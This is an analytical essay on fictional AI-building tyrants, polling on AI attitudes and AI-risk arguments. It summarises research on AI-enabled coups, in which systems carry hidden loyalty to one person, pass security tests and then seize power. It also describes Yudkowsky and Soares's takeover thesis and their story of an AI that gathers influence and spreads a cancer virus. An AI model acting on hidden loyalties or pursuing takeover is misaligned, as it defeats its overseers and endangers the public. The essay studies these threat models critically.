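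ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was much harsher. Its critic found the film morally black and white, with clever people made stupid so that the audience would get the point. In the film, the dangers of AI come from the moral failings of the people who built it, but the critic saw very few real human interactions, so viewers hardly see those failings develop. The critic exempted Garfield, whose Altman is convincing and so charming that you want him to like you. That performance may be more instructive than the Bond villain, because colleagues would have left an obviously sinister man.

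Comparisons with James Bond began with the trailer, released on 8 September. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, complained that a great start-up story had become a Bond film without Bond and was less interesting than what really happened.

Altman told Vanity Fair in October that, apart from his walk, the film would not be "an accurate depiction". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* reports that he saw Garfield in character before the public did, when he went out for coffee while the crew was filming outside his house. Garfield was dressed like him, carried the same backpack and had his mannerisms. Altman's younger brother Jack, a venture capitalist, also conceded only that the walk was accurate. He wrote that he would love a feature film making fun of his brother, but that this didn't look like a good one.

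Altman also denied any part in the film's worst setback, the loss of Amazon as its distributor. Amazon dropped *Artificial* in June 2026, after agreeing a 50-billion-dollar deal with OpenAI. TheWrap dates the deal to February, while Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Are This Fall's Favorite Movie Villains* places the two events only days apart and mentions rumours that the unflattering portraits of Altman and Musk contributed to Amazon's decision. Altman said he had never discussed the film with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and knew of nobody else who had intervened. The timing looks bad for Amazon, but it doesn't show why the company withdrew or whether anyone asked it to.

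### The bunker

Altman singled out the trailer's most memorable scene as false. In it, Garfield walks through an ordinary-looking OpenAI compound into a vault full of guns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman’s Brother Shares Blunt Reaction to Andrew Garfield in ‘Artificial’ Trailer*.

It has some basis in fact. In 2016, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and helped lead OpenAI, he told the New Yorker, "I prep for survival" (reprinted in SFist, 2016). He said he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli gas masks and a big patch of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. He first described the threat of a synthetic virus, because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu much more contagious, and then the threats of an AI that attacks people and nuclear war over scarce resources. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly to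 the New Zealand house of his friend Peter Thiel, another investor.

He never mentioned a bunker in that list, and NDTV points out that there is no credible public evidence that he owns the one in the trailer. The trailer also changes the bunker's meaning by placing it inside an OpenAI compound. Many people store supplies for a pandemic they did nothing to cause, but a man who keeps an armoury at the office where he is building the AI seems to expect his own product to cause the disaster, and to intend to survive it when others won't.

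The best-documented talk of a bunker at OpenAI comes from Sutskever, the film's hero. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the story from *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and assured them that going in would be optional. He thought governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection from people trying to seize it. There is no sign that anyone built the bunker. A scene based on his remark would have been more accurate, but it would have made the film's hero and villain harder to tell apart.

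### The Silicon Valley villain before ChatGPT

Film-makers were casting tech founders as villains years before 2025. In *Prometheus by the Bay*, Hunter and Street (2023) identify the Silicon Valley capitalist as a new type of screen villain, a mad scientist who has shareholders, and find him in *Terminator Genisys* (2015), *Ant-Man* (2015) and *Venom* (2018). Unlike Victor Frankenstein, who wanted knowledge, these men want money and power. They ignore what Hunter and Street call the precautionary principle, the rule that you should leave something alone if you can't tell what it will do and suspect it may be dangerous.

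In *Ant-Man*, Darren Cross has pushed the inventor Hank Pym out of his own company and plans to sell shrinking soldiers to the highest bidder. Carlton Drake in *Venom* tests alien parasites on people, often against their will, so that humans can live in space. In *Terminator Genisys*, Cyberdyne, whose software destroys humanity, has become a consumer company about to launch an operating system for a billion users. Hunter and Street note that its headquarters were modelled on Oracle's, and that two children of Oracle's Larry Ellison were among the film's producers. Each film earned more than 440 million dollars, so a mass audience saw this kind of villain long before *Artificial*.

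Of the three films, only *Genisys* is about a superhuman AI, and it has no real tyrant. Its visionary, John Connor, is a human resistance leader whom the machine has already taken over and sent back in time, and the executives around him are merely greedy. Hunter and Street also chose films that suited their argument and interpreted them closely. They didn't count how many films have such villains or ask viewers what they thought of the characters.

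They suggest in their conclusion that the villains express Hollywood's own fear of losing its cultural dominance to Silicon Valley. If so, screenwriters might have attacked tech founders whatever the public thought of them. Monica Castillo, who reviewed *Artificial* for The A.V. Club, similarly thinks that the directors of 2026 want accountability and can only "punch back" by making films, as she says in The Straits Times' *Hollywood’s fresh take on Big Tech titans*.

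### Do the films lead opinion or follow it?

Pollsters usually ask about AI in general and seldom about founders who want to live forever or rule the world. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported a sharp rise in concern. AP-NORC, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), asked about the pace of development. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. It includes a Quinnipiac poll about the threat to human survival.

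| Date | Films and events | Polls of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | *Terminator Genisys*, *Ant-Man*, *Venom* | |
| November 2021 | | Pew: 37% more concerned than excited |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | | Pew: 38% |
| August 2023 | | Pew: 52% |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns | |
| August 2024 | | Pew: 51% |
| 31 May 2025 | *Mountainhead* | |
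| June 2025 | | Pew: 50% |
| September 2026 | Trailer for *Artificial* | Quinnipiac: 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| 5 October 2026 | Premiere of *Artificial* | |
| 8 October 2026 | | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| 25 December 2026 | *Artificial* due in cinemas | |

*Artificial* can't have caused the opinions in the AP-NORC result, which came out three days after the premiere, because people held them before they could see the film. The same is true of two other hostile films of that autumn, Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, and Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, which reached cinemas on 9 and 16 October. The trailer for *Artificial* may have had an influence, because it spread widely online in September. But Albergotti notes that on the same day as the trailer, OpenAI became the first AI company to solve one of the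 Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which could also have alarmed people that week. In August, Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) had already reported a growing backlash against the industry and its data centres, and Altman's admission that AI leaders had failed to explain the benefits.

The big rise in concern in Pew's figures came between December 2022 and August 2023, about two years before *Mountainhead*. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, since millions of people tried it in those months and it was widely covered in the news. Films may also have contributed, because *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain also came out in 2023. But Hollywood had been making films about dangerous machines for decades, and concern hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, so the arrival of ChatGPT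 explains the sudden rise better than films do.

Pew's survey of June 2025 began little more than a week after *Mountainhead* appeared, and concern about AI was a point lower than the year before. The film may still have made some viewers more worried. If 5 percent of adults had watched it and one in ten of them had become more worried as a result, the national figure would have risen by half a percentage point, which is too little for a poll of a few thousand people to detect.

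The people who make and review these films mostly believe that the films follow public opinion. J. M. Tyree, the editor of Film Quarterly, told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that popular films always reflect the anxieties of the day, and that people now worry about power being concentrated in a few hands. Gizmodo called tech billionaires "an increasingly despised class of person" and welcomed a villain everyone could agree on. ScreenAnarchy expected *Artificial* to win praise because nearly everyone already fears its subject, and The Daily Beast found the film's criticism of these men too familiar to enlighten many viewers. These are critics' impressions, but the production dates fit them. Guadagnino began filming *Artificial* in July 2025, when Pew surveys had found for two years that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

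Sorkin has now written two films about Mark Zuckerberg, which is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman Gets Hollywood's Mark Zuckerberg treatment* (2026) describes *The Social Network* (2010) as fairly sympathetic to Zuckerberg, presenting him as a tragic figure. The magazine attributes Sorkin's return to the subject to the public's turn against social media companies. Between the two films, users' data leaked and Facebook failed to stop incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The writer was the same but the company's record and reputation had worsened, so events probably made the second film different. They could have changed Sorkin's mind directly, though, regardless of public opinion.

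Distrust of tech founders as a group also predates *Mountainhead* and *Artificial*, and it is closer to the films' subject than worry about AI is. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, 82 percent of American voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Advocacy groups choose their questions carefully, and people can distrust an executive's judgement without suspecting that he wants to rule them.

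The films could still be strengthening the public opinion they started out following, or giving people something more definite to fear. The bunker is an example. Altman's survival kit had been public knowledge for ten years, but after the trailer NDTV listed its contents again, alongside a warning from a researcher who had just left Anthropic, another AI company. Some readers will have learned accurate details from that coverage, such as the guns and gas masks, but people who saw only the trailer may believe the vault is real.

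International surveys give some reason to doubt that Hollywood is the main influence on public attitudes to AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous, although American films sell tickets in all of these regions. This is weak evidence too, because how many people watch each film varies by country, as do the threats people face to their jobs and from their governments.

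To measure the effect of *Artificial*, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after it opens. The sample would need to include many people who never see it, because those who do may well have disliked Altman already.

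## What the stories share, and how they compare with the risks researchers describe

The builders in these stories want much the same things, but they get very different results.

| Story | What the builder wants | Method | Who suffers | Does he keep control? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *That Hideous Strength* (1945) | Filostrato and Straik want endless life, a man-made god and absolute rule | Machinery keeps a severed head working | The town of Edgestow, and staff who try to leave | No, spirits speak through the head | Wither and Straik behead Filostrato, and the institute falls |
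| *Crystal Nights* (2008) | Cliff wants to be a god and a ruler, and later to live forever | Evolution inside a very fast computer | Hundreds of millions of Phite tribes | For most of the story | The Phites escape to a universe of their own |
| *Prometheus* (2012) and *Alien: Covenant* (2017) | Weyland wants more life and a creator's standing | An android, David | Two crews and a planet of Engineers | Apparently, until he dies | David takes over the colony ship |
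| *Transcendence* (2014) | Evelyn wants to save her husband, and Will wants knowledge | Mind uploading | The people Will heals and then controls | Evelyn doesn't, and Will may be the machine | Will accepts a virus, and computer networks fail |
| *Pantheon* (2022–2023) | Holstrom wants endless life, godhood and rule | Mind uploading, and a clone to finish the work | Engineers whose minds companies put to work, and the clone | No | The clone helps to defeat him |
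| *Alien: Earth* (2025) | Kavalier wants to make someone cleverer than himself | Children's minds in synthetic bodies | The children and his own staff | No | The children lock him up |
| *Mountainhead* (2025) | Randall wants endless life, and his friends toy with ruling | They try to get hold of a friend's AI | People across Asia | They have no superhuman mind yet | The men go back to making deals |
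| *Artificial* (2026) | Sutskever wants to end hunger and death, and Altman wants to be in charge | A company works towards human-level AI | Colleagues who try to stop Altman | Altman keeps the company | The board dismisses him, and he returns |

The secrecy in these stories fits the usual idea of a lone visionary with a private motive, but the endings mostly don't fit the idea that his own creation punishes him. Lewis's institute hides its purpose, Weyland hides aboard his own ship, and Holstrom's company hides an engineer's mind from his family. Cliff works in a basement, Will in a desert bunker and Kavalier on a private island. Only Filostrato, Kavalier and Holstrom fall to something that they or their companies made. Cliff's burns are a side effect of the Phites' departure, an Engineer kills Weyland, Will accepts a virus that human beings wrote, and the men in *Mountainhead* go unpunished.

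The stories also differ on whether the machine has to disobey before anyone gets hurt. Cliff's famines, Kavalier's tampering with a child's memory and the fake videos in *Mountainhead* all happen while somebody in charge could still stop them. David's massacre of the Engineers happens after his owner has died. Researchers divide similarly between those who mainly fear an AI that obeys its owner and those who mainly fear one that doesn't.

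### Seizing power without followers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways advanced AI could let someone seize power without relying on people who might refuse to help.

A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve their users but secretly serve him. Military robots with this hidden loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest AI to themselves. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until they were powerful enough to act openly.

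Exclusive access appears most often in these stories. Cliff has his crystal, Will has his nanotechnology and Kavalier has his hybrids, and nobody else has anything as good. David in *Prometheus* is also a clear example of hidden loyalty, because he takes instructions from a man the crew believe is dead.

The stories hardly ever show a ruler replacing his soldiers and officials. Will comes closest, since he can use the people he has healed as extra hands. In the stories since 1945, nearly all the would-be rulers are businessmen, but Davidson and his colleagues worry at least as much about presidents, generals and senior officials, who already command the institutions that a coup would have to capture.

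The researchers' remedies are mostly administrative. They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The stories contain very little of this, apart from the limits on Walter and the board that briefly dismisses Altman.

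Sharing the technology is the most contentious remedy. When Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in 2015, they said it would make its technology available to everyone so that no single villain could monopolise it. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the likelier danger was a "Dr. Amoral" who skips the safety tests to finish first, and that publishing the plans would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. Davidson and his colleagues propose sharing much more narrowly, among a few parties who can check one another. Each additional party might still be careless, so the remedy helps against a coup but may make an accident more likely.

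### Does it matter who builds it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear a catastrophe that the AI's makers don't intend. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's good behaviour in training doesn't show what it will want once it has more options. They compare this with human evolution. People mostly ate healthily in the surroundings they evolved in, but later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI's real wants could be just as surprising, and almost any of them could be fatal if the AI were powerful enough. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, gives some examples of how this might happen: without hating anybody, the AI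 could use up the oxygen, produce too much waste heat or make sure that nobody builds a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity usually solves hard technical problems by trial and error, but that it wouldn't survive its first serious error with this one.

The book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, rejects the idea that good people should build AI first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

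Most tyrant stories blame the machine's faults on its maker's. David grows up as arrogant as Weyland. Holstrom's company raises Caspian among liars, and he turns on it. These stories imply that a kinder man would have made a safer machine. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the crew would have been in danger even if Weyland had been a good man. *Transcendence*, with its well-meaning couple, is closer to their view than the other films.

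The builder's character could still affect whether he starts. Julie Dehghani turns down Cliff's offer, so she never has anything to lose control of. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that the people who really understood the threat didn't found AI companies, and that the founders are those who convinced themselves it would be fine. That would make the founders unusual in their optimism but not their morals.

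Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares above 95, according to Konstantinou in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. *Book Review*, on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that most people in AI safety give a much lower probability of a catastrophic rebellion, something like 5, 15 or 30 percent. The Argument's reviewer was convinced that a superintelligence could kill everyone if it wanted to, but thought the book barely defended two of its assumptions: that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs. Lawfare adds that the book doesn't settle whether a hostile AI would win.

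Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, disputes the idea that wanting something leads to wanting power. He says that wanting to cross the street doesn't make him want to conquer the city. This is a good reply to the claim that every goal leads to conquest, but it is less reassuring about an AI with a huge, open-ended job, for which more money and computers would always be useful. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do such jobs.

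The disagreement about character is about whether the AI will do what its builder wants. If it won't, his character makes little difference once he has begun, but if it will, his character and the checks on him matter enormously. Konstantinou fears the second case, in which alignment (getting an AI to share its makers' goals) succeeds and the goals are those of a few executives, investors and military leaders.

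Alexander took the other side in 2015. He wrote that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because having anybody in control would be more than humanity has a right to expect. This assumes that a tyrant is always better than extinction. Filostrato wanted a ruler who could bring the dead back to punish them, and it is not obvious that anyone should prefer that to extinction. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen does not rank the two outcomes. He argues that the basic danger is the raw power that superintelligence gives, and that people who find a rogue machine implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk.

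### The people missing from the plot

In tyrant stories, a man builds a machine that might kill him because he is obsessed. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real reasons are mostly ordinary ones (money, status, rivalry and wishful thinking), and they call this "normal human behavior". They mention two men who had no wish to rule anyone: Thomas Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning with the product he insisted was safe, and Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded.

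Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people in the industry have got used to appalling odds. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, so even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. The comparison is rough because the engineers calculate their figure, while Amodei is guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably reply that having to guess is a further reason for alarm.

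A story can hardly portray a thousand employees, so Cliff gets by with Lucien Crace and a handful of experts. A real company depends on large numbers of people, each of whom can tell himself that the work would go on without him. Each may be right about his own resignation, but if they all resigned together, the company would have to stop. Egan has Cliff make a version of this excuse, which probably does more harm when a whole workforce believes it.

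Most fictional tyrants also own their companies outright, so they have no investors to please, and competition seldom forces their decisions. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that carelessness can be good for business. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both firms are still giants. A founder who slowed down might lose his customers to someone less cautious. Stopping a successful company from outside is also hard. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* suggests that a dangerous AI would be so valuable that unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

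Governments appear in these stories mainly as customers or latecomers. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to take governments more seriously. He says militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually think of such weapons as something terrorists might make with an AI's help. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) classes biological weapons and attacks on computer systems as catastrophic misuse, a separate category from loss of control and the concentration of power. Tyrant stories contain plenty of lost control and concentrated power, but very little misuse of this kind.

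Some critics of the industry think its leaders' personalities are the problem. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport blames the "eccentric way" in which a small group of companies pursues AI, and says they are too weird to be trusted to act reasonably. On this view, more sensible people could continue AI research fairly safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the sensible people to fail as well. The disagreement matters for policy because replacing a few executives is much easier than halting an industry.

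### Whether to argue from stories at all

Yudkowsky objected to using fiction in this debate long before he wrote the book. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the people he spoke to began with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He said they treated the films as if they were reports of something that had happened on another planet, even though they didn't believe them.

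He gives several reasons why this goes wrong. Writers choose events that are fun to watch, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Writers also can't leave details uncertain. A forecaster can give a 30 percent chance that the hero's weapon is a sword and a 20 percent chance that it is a crowbar, but a writer has to choose one weapon.

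In his main argument, Yudkowsky counts information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He supposes that the plot of *The Matrix* is so detailed that picking it out from all the other possible futures would take 100 bits. Someone who asks whether it will come true has skipped the first 98, which are needed to find out which futures deserve attention, and is arguing about the last two.

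The tyrant's plot has the same weakness. It might need five things to happen: one man gets far ahead, he wants to rule, he keeps his work secret, the machine succeeds, and it then turns on him. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. A good film makes them feel like one event. The film also affects what people ask afterwards. A viewer who has just seen *Ex Machina* may wonder whether the head of an AI company is another Nathan Bateman and never ask how the company tests its products.

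The political scientist Diana Schaub defended the use of stories in a debate about much longer lives. An opponent wanted her to consider the available evidence that people had gained a couple of decades of life in the previous century and seemed none the worse. She replied in *Eros and Thanatos* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that this reveals little about living for a thousand years. Where no data exist, she thought, literature, including science fiction, probably offers more to reflect on than any other source.

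Schaub is right that the lack of data leaves a gap, but that doesn't make a novelist's guess evidence. Stories are more useful for testing arguments. Dehghani's objection to Cliff's race holds whether or not anybody owns such a computer. A story can also draw attention to a possibility, as *Prometheus* does with an android that secretly works for someone else. Neither use requires the reader to believe the events are likely.

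Yudkowsky still uses fiction himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which quietly gathers money and influence and then engineers a virus that gives people cancer, so that they depend on it for treatment. He and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction. Konstantinou found the story baroque and thin. The story is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, because he and Soares argue for their conclusion separately. But readers may well remember the cancer virus better than the argument, which is what Yudkowsky had warned about.

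### Is it wrong to want to live forever?

Deavel (2024), in *The Underbelly of the Pursuit of Immortality*, traces stories about the search for immortality back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and finds that, with some notable exceptions, fiction treats the search as understandable but misguided, and perhaps catastrophic. Because the AI-building tyrant belongs to this tradition, the audience already expects disaster when Weyland or Randall says that he doesn't want to die.

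*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), first written in 2001, reverses the pattern. Its tyrant is death, portrayed as a dragon taller than a cathedral that demands ten thousand people every day. After failing to kill the dragon, people find reasons to accept it. They say that it belongs to the natural order, that being eaten is part of being human, and that it keeps the population down. When some of them propose a weapon, the king puts them off and the public is sceptical. People eventually build the weapon, which kills the dragon, and the king regrets the delay.

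The people who want to defeat death are the fable's heroes. They work in the open, ask for public money and save everyone, which makes them very unlike Filostrato. The villains, if it has any, are the respectable people who argued for doing nothing.

Bostrom makes his case look easy by portraying death as a slimy, hungry creature with no useful function. Platypus Innovation (2019), a personal blog, replies that death does have a function, which is to remove the greedy and the power-hungry. It adds that rich people who expected to live for centuries might hoard their money to pay for the extra years. The blogger does not want to fund an "eternal Zuckerbergian Elite", and calls eternal life in return for money and obedience a lousy deal.

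It would be a lousy deal, but that is an objection to the terms. Elections and term limits remove healthy rulers, and taxes can break up a fortune while its owner is alive. If the usefulness of death were a good reason not to prevent it, doctors ought to let powerful patients die of curable cancers. The blogger's worry is much stronger in countries where only death removes the ruler. There, a treatment that only he could afford would be a disaster for everyone else.

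Holm (2004), in *Slaying the dragon of the ages*, raised a different difficulty with Bostrom's fable. Longer lives would mean fewer trains carrying victims up the dragon's mountain, but only true immortality would stop the trains, and for a creature with a body that seems to mean being indestructible. Holm says Bostrom offers some evidence that longer life is a realistic hope, but questions whether immortality is. The tyrants in these stories face the same problem. A man who could expect another healthy century might settle for it, but one who insists on never dying has to guard against every accident, rival and power cut, which could give him a reason to control other people.

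The wish to prolong life is therefore a poor way to identify the villain. Evelyn wants her husband to live, just as parents want a sick child to live. Filostrato is dangerous because of the terms on which he would grant longer life, and he would be just as dangerous if he planned to provide clean water on those terms.

### Ted Chiang and the company as monster

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people who fear superintelligence are describing themselves. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries keeps getting better at it until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields.

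Chiang argues that technology companies already behave like the strawberry machine, pursuing one goal without regard for the consequences and wiping out every competitor. The machine lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. Managers have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang says superintelligence could take almost any form, including that of a mathematician who proves theorems nobody can follow, but Silicon Valley created "a devil in their own image" by imagining it as a ruthless monopolist.

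Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves nothing. He grants that companies and superintelligent machines might well be alike, since both pursue a goal without caring about everything else people value. But a fusion power plant resembles a star, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) asks why, if companies can do such damage, an AI couldn't.

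Alexander also disputes the history. He says the idea came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the tycoons took it up later. Konstantinou notes that the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute, so the two groups were not entirely separate. Konstantinou also partly agrees with Chiang, since he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares model their AI on a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire. But where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and on that question Alexander has a much stronger argument.

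Chiang is more persuasive about companies than about machines. He rejected the theory that technology firms stir up fear of AI to distract people from the firms' own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from the distraction, was fairly complacent about AI. Researchers have since tested that theory by experiment. Chiang later told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, as the University of Notre Dame reported in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

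Chiang's essay is also a problem for tyrant stories. They make one man the source of the ruthlessness, so the audience can feel that the matter is settled when an Engineer kills him or his children lock him up. If Chiang is right that the market weakens the judgement of whoever is in charge, Weyland's company will appoint a successor and continue as before.

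## What surveys and interviews find about viewers

To find out whether films change what viewers think of AI, researchers have mostly asked people what they watch and what they think of AI, then looked for a connection. None of their questions was about tyrants. The connections they found are mostly weak and don't all point the same way.

### How stories might change beliefs

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre slowly shifts what people believe about the world. The communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s while studying television violence. Someone who sees several murders an evening for years may come to overestimate how common murder is, although no single programme persuaded them. Later researchers applied the idea to separate genres, because science fiction portrays the world differently from, for example, hospital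 dramas.

If cultivation theory is right, seeing *Prometheus* once should hardly matter. A viewer would have to see characters like Peter Weyland again and again before expecting anyone who builds a powerful AI to want to rule. The genre would also have to be fairly consistent, and it isn't, since the same viewer may spend far more hours watching Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*.

Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could affect viewers in a single evening. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued that absorbed people dispute less of what a story implies, so they are more likely to accept it. A viewer caught up in Evelyn Caster's grief in *Transcendence* may not ask whether a few electrodes could copy a brain, and may leave the cinema thinking that uploading is closer than it is. The two processes can also reinforce each other, because people who get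 absorbed in a genre enjoy it and watch more of it.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

If a survey finds that people who watch a lot of science fiction are keener on AI, the films may have made them keen. But people who already like the idea of intelligent machines may choose films about them, as a student who hopes to be uploaded one day might choose *Transcendence*. Something else may also explain both. For example, a girl whose mother is an engineer may grow up liking both computers and *Star Trek*.

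General faith in science could lead people both to watch science fiction and to favour AI. *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison of attitudes in many countries, found that believing in the benefits of science and technology predicted a favourable view of AI more consistently than anything else it examined. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to their trust in science and to whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. If people who trust science also watch more science fiction, viewers will look keener on AI even if the films don't affect their attitudes.

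Researchers can adjust for trust in science, age or education only if they measured them. Interviewing the same people twice helps establish the order of events, since a change of opinion in September can't have caused someone's viewing in March. Something unmeasured could still have caused both the viewing and the change of opinion, so randomised studies, in which researchers randomly assign what people watch, are better evidence of an effect.

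### Do viewers support AI more?

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked how often people watched science fiction, with four possible answers from "less often" than a few times a month to "nearly every day". They also asked whether people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether, and combined these three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

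Watching science fiction made almost no difference to support for AI. After adjustment for education, party, respect for scientific authority and other factors, each step up in viewing frequency went with 0.04 points more support in March. In the autumn, it went with 0.02 points more among people who had started with the same opinion. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The most frequent viewers are three steps above the least frequent, so the autumn figure implies a difference of 0.06 points between them on a four-point scale. With the margin of error, that difference could be anywhere from about an eighth of a point less support to a quarter of a point more. A small effect is therefore possible, but a large one across the whole audience looks unlikely.

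An average near zero can occur when groups move in opposite directions, and Brewer and colleagues found some sign of this. The table shows how much support they would predict from different kinds of people in the autumn.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
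| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, and fans who often talked about technology became less so. Brewer and colleagues had expected the result for news. They checked 114 news stories from that year and found that 55 percent presented AI as progress and 33 percent as a danger, so fans may have learned from the news to regard murderous computers as far-fetched. They suggest the other result arose because people prefer to talk about the frightening films. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the figures, and nobody recorded the conversations. All these combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's opinions.

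In this survey, science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI only if they followed technology news. Other researchers have cited it as evidence that science fiction viewers in general are more supportive.

In March, respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films, and 13 percent described some danger. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a film, but no more likely to describe a danger. People who mentioned a film supported AI about as much as everyone else, so associating AI with the Terminator apparently doesn't make people want to stop it.

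An earlier survey did link science fiction to fear. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's influence, describes a representative survey of 1,541 American adults by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee in 2015. About 26 percent reported moderate or high fear of robots and AI, and people who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid, even after adjustment for factors such as age and education. This is compatible with what Brewer and colleagues found, because people can fear a technology without opposing it.

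### Viewers who find the films realistic

How seriously people take films may affect their expectations of AI more than how many they see. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Asked to tick what AI can do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs and 228 chose taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to choose a takeover.

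Nader and colleagues then compared the 455 respondents who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically with the 175 who thought it doesn't. They reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread, but their counts can be converted into percentages.

| Belief about AI | Finds the depictions realistic | Finds them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
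| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about its future (of those who took a side) | 83% | 64% |

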